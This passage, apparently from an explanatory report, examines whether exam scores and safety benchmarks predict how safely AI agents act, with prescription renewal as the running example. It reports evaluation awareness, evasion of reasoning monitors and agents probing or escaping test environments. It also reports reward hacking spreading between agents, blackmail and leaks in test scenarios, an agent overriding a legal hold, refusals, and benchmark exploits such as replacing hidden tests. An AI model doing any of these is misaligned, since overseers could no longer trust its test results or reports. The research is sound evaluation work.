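The most and least successful models were both among the three with the most unsafe actions. Differences among the top five could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the rate of unsafe actions runs from 8% to 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues wrote the trap tasks to provoke violations, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary office work.

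Without the detailed instructions, the six models completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in at most 4% of the trap tasks. They seemed safe because they could do so little. GPT-5.4's low rate of unsafe actions was also partly due to 39 runs in which it refused to continue after a warning that authentication was disabled, although the same model continued normally in different agent software.

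One failure shows how a safety rule can cause harm. A legal review told agents not to amend any contracts until the client had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, found this instruction. But its own instructions included a warning about commands hidden in documents, so it dismissed the legal review as one of these and changed all five contracts. With OpenClaw, the same model never broke the legal review's rule.

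All six models also probed the test environment itself, for example by trying to open its databases. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems.

### Do exam scores predict safe conduct?

Some of what researchers call safety clearly rises with exam scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave 26 chat models a general capability score based on 12 benchmarks, including MedQA and MMLU. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with that score. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting such gains in capability as progress on safety.

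The correlation was negative for two tests of how models behave: −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games, and −0.67 for a test of whether models avoid simply repeating the answer a user prefers. Exam scores therefore seem to indicate reasonably well whether a model knows what it should do, but not whether it will do it. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each case.

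Wang and colleagues combined each model's MMLU and GPQA exam scores into one measure and compared it with the model's competence and conduct. Among 20 models, the measure correlated at +0.60 with success on 40 customer-service tasks. Among 21 models, it correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, where each model made 100 decisions. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or a leak in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%.

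The data do not establish that smarter models are less safe. The 95% interval for the −0.44 correlation runs from −0.85 to +0.09. When Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22. Among the 19 added models alone, it was +0.07. A real negative relation remains possible, because the larger group includes the original models and its interval still includes −0.44.

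In tests by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, models with higher exam scores were somewhat better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. The correlation was +0.34 among 41 models (interval +0.03 to +0.60). In the 2024 data from Ren and colleagues, more capable models did somewhat worse on three jailbreak tests, with correlations from −0.28 to −0.43. These results suggest that exam scores have no consistent relation to safe conduct, because even the direction of the correlation depends on the behaviour and the models tested.

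The evidence is firmer that exam scores relate differently to competence and to conduct. Among the 20 models with both results, the correlation of exam scores with completing customer-service tasks was 1.00 higher than their correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks (interval 0.49 to 1.48). Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the customer-service tasks with the added models, so this difference may not hold for newer ones.

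Models with similar exam scores also behaved very differently depending on the developer. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Higher exam scores tended to go with safer behaviour among OpenAI's eight models (+0.59), but with less safe behaviour among Mistral's four (−1.00). Training choices are a plausible reason for these differences, but the study can't show this. A model may also behave well in a fictional scenario because it recognises that it is being tested.

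Newer models do seem to follow some rules better. Rabanser and colleagues found fewer violations among recent models on τ-bench. Newer models also tend to score higher on exams, so exam scores and rule-following may well rise together over several years. But developers also train their models to follow rules, so higher exam scores needn't be the cause of the improvement, and they are weak evidence of which of two current models is safer.

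### Safety scores that reward the wrong thing

A shop that gives up on exam scores and looks at safety scores instead can still be misled. R-Judge is a set of 571 records of agents' work, and a model has to label each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision, the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

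Now take a program that answers "unsafe" every time. It finds every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals π, the share of records that really are unsafe, which gives

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.70. If nine in ten records were unsafe, the program would score 0.95.

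The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, is 0.5, no better than guessing. In the refund example, an agent that treated every customer as an impostor would refuse legitimate refunds along with fraudulent ones.

Other tests count an agent as safe when it tries to do harm and fails. AgentHarm, for example, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The best of 18 models was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose balanced accuracy on R-Judge was 0.52. We can't tell from its AgentHarm score whether it was careful or merely incapable.

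Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion "not applicable" when the agent never reached the relevant step, because an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it and shouldn't get credit for that. In one set of runs, 19.1% of the safety criteria for one model were not applicable. They also scored correctness separately from safety. When a pushy customer asked about a late delivery and demanded confidential details about the supplier, two of the three models met every correctness criterion in Singapore's runs, but both had a safety failure in every run. The third model was slightly less correct and had no safety failures.

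Few safety benchmarks measure how much harm a failure would do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which count sending an impostor $20 and sending one $2,000 as the same failure. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

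## Performance with and without a person checking

Suppose an agent prepares prescription renewals for a year while a doctor approves each one, and hardly any wrong prescriptions reach patients. That record is much better evidence than an exam score, but it reflects the combined work of the agent and the doctor, so it doesn't by itself show that the clinic can let the agent work alone.

The clinic needs to know how the agent would perform alone in live use, with whatever patients, records and software faults it encounters. An exam measures how the model performs alone on prepared tasks, while a supervised trial measures how a person and a model perform together. Both are easier to measure than unsupervised performance in live use, so people tend to use them as substitutes.

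### How review hides errors

Suppose the agent prepares 10,000 renewals and gets 200 of them wrong, an error rate of 2%. The doctor catches 90% of these errors, so 20 wrong prescriptions reach patients. A clinic that looks only at what patients receive sees an error rate of 0.2%. If the doctor stops checking, all 200 wrong prescriptions reach patients.

If the agent's error rate is *e* and the doctor catches a share *c* of the errors, the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*). Very different agents can produce the same result:

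| | Agent's errors per 10,000 renewals | Share the doctor catches | Errors that reach patients | Errors that would reach patients without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 200 | 90% | 20 | 200 |
| Clinic B | 40 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| Clinic C | 25 | 20% | 20 | 25 |

Clinic C has a good agent and an inattentive doctor, so it would lose little if the doctor stopped reviewing the agent's work. Without review, Clinic A would have ten times as many errors.

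A clinic can learn more by keeping the agent's original drafts and counting the doctor's corrections. This count misses the errors the doctor overlooked, but a second doctor can help estimate them. Suppose the first doctor finds 180 errors, the second independently finds 160, and 144 appear on both lists. The first doctor found 90% of the errors that the second found (144 of 160), so the first doctor's list probably contains about 90% of all the errors, which puts the total at about 200. If some errors look so plausible that both doctors tend to miss them, the true total is higher.

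The agent may also get worse once the doctor stops checking its work, because its uncorrected errors will stay in the records it reads for the next renewal.

### When the reviewer makes things worse

Doctors can also overrule the agent when it is right. Suppose a doctor catches half of the agent's 200 errors and wrongly changes 3% of the 9,800 correct renewals. That leaves 100 of the agent's errors and adds 294 new ones, so 394 errors reach patients instead of 200.

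If the doctor wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct renewals, review increases the number of errors whenever

(1 − *e*)*f* > *ec*.

If an agent is wrong 2% of the time and a doctor catches half of its errors, review lowers accuracy once the doctor wrongly changes more than about 1% of correct renewals. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.2%, the limit falls to about 0.1%, so a reviewer can more easily lower the accuracy of a better agent. These counts ignore severity, though, and the agent's errors may be more harmful than the doctor's.

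Bean and colleagues, who ran the Oxford experiment with members of the public, describe similar results in two medical studies. In both, the AI system alone did better than the doctors who used it. In one study, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it. In the other, physicians who used a language model did only marginally better on diagnosis problems than physicians who didn't. Health professionals often struggle to judge an AI system's recommendations and decide how much weight to give them.

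These results are a reason to improve how doctors and models work together, but they are weak evidence for removing the doctor. Somebody had already taken the X-ray or written the diagnosis problem, so the AI system worked alone on a prepared task, not in live use. A doctor who lowers average accuracy may also prevent a few of the worst errors, which the average wouldn't show.

Reviewers can also approve too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. The doctor at Clinic A sees 49 correct renewals for every wrong one and may start to approve them at a glance. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, although a search would have shown that the decisions didn't exist. A model's tone does little to help a hurried reviewer spot errors, since nearly all the wrong answers in Descrybe's comparison of legal tools showed no sign of doubt. To measure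 how often its own doctors approve errors, a clinic could add renewals with known errors to their queue, block those renewals from reaching the pharmacy, and count how many the doctors approve.

A supervised trial doesn't show how well the agent would perform alone. Good results may depend on a careful doctor, and poor results may come from a doctor who overrules the agent's good advice.

### Models that recognise tests

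The clinic could instead test the agent alone, on invented patients. But the agent may recognise that the patients are invented and behave differently with real ones. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is probably testing it. The model may mention this in its answer or written reasoning, or the recognition may be detectable only in its internal activity. OpenAI also uses a broader term, "metagaming", for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the situation the prompt describes.

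By autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already often recognising tests and telling researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). The measured rates have since risen. During safety audits, Anthropic has an investigator examine a model's internal activity, and a second model then scores each audit record from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the recognition appears to have influenced a specific choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

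OpenAI's models show a similar trend. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 43%, because the tests and scoring differ. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so counts of evaluation awareness based on written reasoning may be too low.

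It is much less clear how this recognition changes what models do. Anthropic's 43% suggests it often affects some choice, but cheema points out that the company says little about whether behaviour gets better or worse, or by how much. A model that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully, or it might take more risks because it assumes no real patient can be harmed.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether telling a model it is being tested changes how often it cheats. In a test environment that tempted it to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the researcher added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The researcher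 calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the added sentence was far more explicit than anything an agent would normally find in a test.

Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across the researcher's wider set of such environments, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a trap. A clinic that relied on the trap tests might therefore have overestimated the newer model's honesty.

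OpenAI's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But according to the newsletter Transformer, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation awareness much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The improvement may be real, or the newer model may have been better at recognising the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

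In the worst case, an agent's ability to recognise tests hides its violations, just as a reviewer hides its errors. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of cases it takes to be real, and never in cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of test cases, testers will see a violation rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in live use. If the agent behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, the two rates will match. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and it matters more than how often an agent recognises tests.

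Mowshowitz argues that similar safety scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. His argument is plausible, but it depends on how much the newer model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, and the published summary doesn't include that figure.

Knowledge exams are much less vulnerable to this problem. A model that recognises a MedQA question still has to work out which drug raises potassium, and the exam is meant to measure its best effort. Psychologists call this maximum performance, as distinct from typical performance, which is what a person usually does. Safe conduct is a matter of typical performance. A clinic wants to know whether the agent looks for a recent blood test when the request seems routine and it doesn't suspect that somebody is watching. Models usually recognise a risk when somebody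 describes it to them, so suspecting a test may be enough to make them behave correctly.

Realistic safety tests are also hard to disguise, because the tester has to give the agent a reason to break a rule, and a conspicuous temptation can make the situation look staged. Exams usually don't need a disguise. The main exception is an exam on which a high score could lead to restrictions, such as a test of dangerous biological knowledge, because a model might deliberately do badly. Mowshowitz raises this possibility for GPT-6.2's biology results, although more as a general worry than because of the scores themselves.

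### When the colleague is another agent

A clinic might have a second agent instead of a doctor check the first agent's work, or it might divide the work among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, with a manager dividing the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were given a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least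 $1,445. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

The researchers ran most set-ups about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs, which meant 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

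A second task asked for a program that recommends news articles, where the safety goal was to avoid misinformation and the business goal was to attract views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A clinic therefore couldn't use a model's general capability, or its results on one team task, to predict how it would behave in another team.

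Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Another model read the agents' records and checked whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed sick patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview did all three less often in teams. Each programmer tended to stay within its assigned part, which is sensible for an individual but can leave nobody responsible for the whole program.

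Across the five models, single agents had an average advantage of 24 points on the sepsis task. This advantage shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, so the adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the advantage only from 12 points to 10.

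The researchers then tried to make the teams safer. The table shows the average change in safety score, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Have the manager write a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Put one programmer in charge of overall safety | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Add both the document and the safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
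| Use a single agent instead | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Combining the document with a safety lead worked most reliably. The gains from the group chat on the sepsis task and from the safety lead on the news task could be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. Unlike the reviewers, the lead had the authority to change any part of the program. All the models came from one company. Both tasks also forced a choice between safety and business goals, so the gap may be smaller in work without that conflict.

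Agents can also learn bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round of work, and most used GPT-5.6 Luna.

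When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated, even though the shared record was still empty and they had not seen any other agent do it. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents may have taken a description of the checking process as permission to cheat.

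Better checking reduced cheating less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected work still cheated. In another experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. A reviewer can therefore block bad work and still leave an example for other agents to copy. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

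Agents who had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on new work within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But the spread depended heavily on the task. On one of the two problems used, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

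Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so copying the cheat isn't inevitable. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, and how the models rank may depend on the setting. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and most began with a planted cheat.

At least one case comes from outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that decided to continue a real cyberattack and cited other agents' actions as justification. A test of that agent alone would have left out those actions. Vaid recommends that developers also test models while showing them other agents' graded work.

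## Tests that come closer to the work

Before any patient relies on a renewal agent, a clinic can test it under conditions much closer to the job than those of an exam. The clinic can change the cases, the people involved, the working conditions or the scoring, and each change exposes different failures.

| Test design | Failure it can detect | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, unpublished cases | Reliance on leaked answers, or tuning to a public test | Doctors' time to write and check cases | New cases in an exam format still leave out most of the job |
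| Cases with facts missing | Renewing without asking for a recent blood test | An answer for anything the agent might ask | Favours agents that ask too many questions |
| Real patients | Misunderstandings between patient and agent | Recruitment, consent and staff who can step in | Volunteers may differ from ordinary patients |
| Repeated runs with reworded requests and faulty tools | Lucky passes, or a duplicate order after a timeout | Every extra run costs as much as the first | An agent can make the same mistake every time |
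| Scoring by severity of harm | Dangerous errors behind a good average | A panel to rate the errors | The result depends on the panel's scale |
| Cases where the agent should stop or ask | Renewals that needed a doctor | Matching cases where renewal is right | An agent that refuses everything looks safe |
| Replay of past requests | Common failures in ordinary use | Access to private data and a realistic copy of the tools | Rare failures may not appear |

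Only replay has been compared directly with rates measured after release. The evidence for the other designs is mostly that they reveal failures an exam can't.

### New cases and missing facts

Testing a system on new cases keeps leaked answers from inflating its score and shows whether developers have tuned it to a public test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for industrial maintenance agents that ranked teams on public tasks and then on hidden ones. Among 20 teams in the planning contest, the two rankings correlated at 0.69, but average scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. Among 13 teams whose agents had to carry out the work, the correlation was −0.13. With so few teams, the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to +0.45, so the second result is only weak evidence that public rankings fail to predict hidden ones.

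Hidden tasks can still differ from the job. Leading models scored about 95% on Spain's new medical exams, which suggests that new questions alone wouldn't reveal much about how they handle renewals. A clinic would learn more from a random sample of last month's requests. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling.

Each case should also start with only the information the agent would have in live use. In the lisinopril example, the potassium result should appear only if the agent opens the laboratory records, and the patient should mention the salt substitute only if the agent asks about his diet. If the live system can't see a hospital's records, a test that includes them will overestimate how well the system performs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the state's renewal trial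 should require access to patients' existing health records.

An agent that asked every patient 40 questions would find most of the missing facts, but many patients would give up. The test should therefore count questions as well as errors. It should also include some real patients, because the simulated patients in the Oxford experiment poorly predicted how real people would do.

### Repeated runs, severity and stopping

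If the clinic has 200 cases, it could run each one five times as written, five times with the request reworded and five times with a faulty tool, for a total of 3,000 runs. "I need more blood pressure tablets" should lead to the same decision as "please refill my lisinopril". If the laboratory system returns an error, the agent should try again or refer the patient, not assume that the missing result was normal.

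The clinic should count how often all the runs are correct, not just how often they agree, because an agent can fail consistently, as the coding agents in *Confident and Wrong* (2026) did.

Counting errors separately at each level of harm distinguishes needless referrals from dangerous renewals. Rabanser and colleagues point out that safety engineers assess the probability of a failure separately from its consequences. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If a clinic instead combined all errors into one score, with one point for a needless referral and 100 for a severe error, an agent that made 100 needless referrals would score the same as one that had seriously harmed a patient.

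Cases that call for stopping need careful scoring too. In Lin and colleagues' SafeActBench, an agent fails if it refuses before finishing the relevant investigation. A clinic could pair each case where the agent should stop with a similar one where renewal is right, so that an agent couldn't do well by always refusing.

### Realistic tasks with faulty scoring

A realistic task can still produce a misleading score. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable airline ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried an agent that did nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the grader only checked that the bookings hadn't changed. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%. A capable agent may well have refused for the right reasons, but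 its score doesn't distinguish that from doing nothing.

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch such faults. One part covers task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Another covers outcome validity, which means that a pass really shows the agent completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. Some of the faults were serious:

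- In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could replace the hidden tests with one that always passed and score 100% without solving anything.
- KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, checked too few kinds of input and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- In OSWorld, which tests general computer use, changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks. This lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 points.

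An agent can therefore be better or worse than its score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examines 150 runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures, to separate the agents' own mistakes from grading errors and broken tasks. A clinic can review failures on its own tests in the same way. It can also run an agent that does nothing, which should fail, and a scripted correct solution, which should pass. Lin and colleagues ran a scripted correct solution for all 656 of their cases.

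A test may grade answers correctly and still reward an ability it wasn't meant to measure. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a test's protocol valid if an agent needs the intended ability to earn the score. They used an AI judge, usually GPT-5.5, to search 2,385 records of agents' work on 15 benchmarks for shortcuts that had earned credit. On Frontier Science, where agents were supposed to work out research problems themselves, the judge flagged 331 of 494 passing runs. In most of the flagged runs, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution.

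Where they had a fair comparison, the researchers measured the effect as

*G* = *S*<sub>exploit</sub> − *S*<sub>intended</sub>,

the score with the shortcut minus the score without it. In one set of Frontier Science runs, those that closely matched the source averaged 0.850 out of 1 and the rest averaged 0.403, so *G* was about 0.45. On WildClawBench, an empty submission received full marks, which gives a *G* of 1.

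These cases show how large the distortion can be, but not how common it is. For five of the benchmarks, the researchers examined only runs that already looked suspicious. The judge also made mistakes when checked against human labels, missing 9 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagging 2 of 12 genuine ones. Five test suites had no findings, but four of them were internal, so that result is harder to check.

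Looking up a published solution is often good practice at work. It's a problem here only because the benchmark was supposed to measure independent reasoning. The same problem would arise in a renewal test if the patient record still contained the doctor's decision. The agent could pass by copying it, but would have nothing to copy in live use. Reading the agent's logs would reveal the copying, and also any rules the agent broke while scoring well, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out.

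### Replaying real requests

Replay starts from what users actually asked, so nobody has to guess. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with an existing model and remove details that could identify the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
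3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to label misbehaviour in those replies, and treat its frequency as a forecast.
5. After release, label live conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and deceiving users about tools. They revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release, but fixed them before looking at the live results.

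Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are about 100 times as common as others, so a forecast that only separated the common kinds from the rare ones would also correlate well with the results.

A harder test compares replay with the simple assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, replay was not more accurate overall. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Replay was therefore most useful for larger changes in behaviour, which are also the changes a clinic would most need to be warned about.

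Replay did better than a more conventional test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 comparisons where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and the conventional test 7 times. Models were also far less likely to treat replayed conversations as tests.

The worst forecast concerned a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live system. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

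Such copying is harder with agents. A clinic can't let an untested agent send real prescriptions during a replay, so something has to stand in for the pharmacy's system. Williams and colleagues tested this kind of substitute on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model simulated the result of each tool call, using the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to some services. A judging model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but only 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked the extra help. The simulations were realistic, but realism is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast of how a new agent behaves after release.

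Replay has other limits. The main study tested only the next reply, so it couldn't follow a mistake through a long task. If a new renewal agent asks about salt substitutes and the old one never did, the record contains no answer. The same grading model labels the forecast and the live results, so any misbehaviour it overlooks will be missing from both. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. OpenAI uses replay alongside targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures.

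Outside researchers usually can't obtain private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. A clinic is better placed than most outsiders because it already has its own renewal requests, but it would still need a lawful way to use them and enough of them to reveal uncommon errors.

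### A study for prescription renewal

Replay's track record comes mostly from chat, so it doesn't show which test would best predict an agent's prescription errors. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes they're meant to represent. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic's 99% agreement with clinicians convinced the company's founders that its system could safely renew prescriptions, and impressed Utah officials. But agreement on treatment plans doesn't show that a system will notice when a familiar drug has become dangerous.

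A direct comparison of the tests could work like this:

1. Choose about 40 renewal systems, including many with similar exam scores.
2. Give every system a medical exam and each of the candidate tests.
3. Use the exam and each test to predict every system's rate of severe errors, and publish the predictions before collecting live results.
4. Assign real renewal requests to the systems at random. Record each system's decision, and have a doctor review it before anything reaches the pharmacy.
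5. Have doctors who don't know the test scores rate the severity of every error.
6. Calculate how much each test improves on predictions from the exam alone, using systems that played no part in fitting the predictions.

The study would have to define a severe error in advance. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic's system checks for new warning signs, drug interactions and reasons not to take a drug, and refers uncertain cases to a clinician. A severe error could be a renewal that misses one of these problems and could plausibly put the patient in hospital. Wrongly refusing to renew a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly should count too.

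Some harm takes longer to appear. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which asked the state to suspend the trial, warned that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The study would therefore need to follow some patients for at least a year. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the Utah agreement requires the company to measure satisfaction and speed, but these measures wouldn't reveal this harm because patients may be happy with a fast renewal of the wrong drug.

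A test can predict errors well and still add nothing to the exam. Let *r*<sub>E</sub> be the correlation between exam scores and safe performance, *r*<sub>T</sub> the same correlation for the new test, and *r*<sub>ET</sub> the correlation between the exam and the test. Together, the two account for this share of the variation in safe performance:

*R*² = (*r*<sub>E</sub>² + *r*<sub>T</sub>² − 2*r*<sub>E</sub>*r*<sub>T</sub>*r*<sub>ET</sub>) / (1 − *r*<sub>ET</sub>²).

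Suppose the exam's correlation with safe performance is 0.4, so the exam alone accounts for 16% of the variation in safe performance. Adding a replay test that has a correlation of 0.6 with safe performance and 0.5 with the exam raises the total to about 37%. If the clinic instead adds a test that has a correlation of 0.4 with safe performance and 0.9 with the exam, the total rises to only about 17%, so the clinic could skip that test even if it looked realistic.

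Forty systems would give only a rough estimate. If a test's observed correlation with safe performance were 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.77. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) uses ten agent benchmarks with published results for 12 to 101 systems each. At the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.04 to 0.87 with 12 systems and from 0.46 to 0.71 with 101. Systems that share a model aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

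The number of patients is a bigger obstacle. Suppose one system makes one severe error per 1,000 renewals and another makes two. After 5,000 renewals each, we would expect five errors and ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 20,000 each, we would expect 20 and 40, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. Testing forty systems this way would take 800,000 requests. Utah's trial received 2,317 from January to September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic says there were no adverse events, but a system that averages one severe error per 1,000 renewals would have a better than even chance of making none in 600.

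Researchers could use fewer requests by giving every system the same ones, since no decision takes effect before a doctor approves it. Then 20,000 requests might be enough. But 40 systems can't all question the same patient, so this would work only for decisions based on the record. Doctors could also save time by reviewing every high-risk request and a random sample of the rest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

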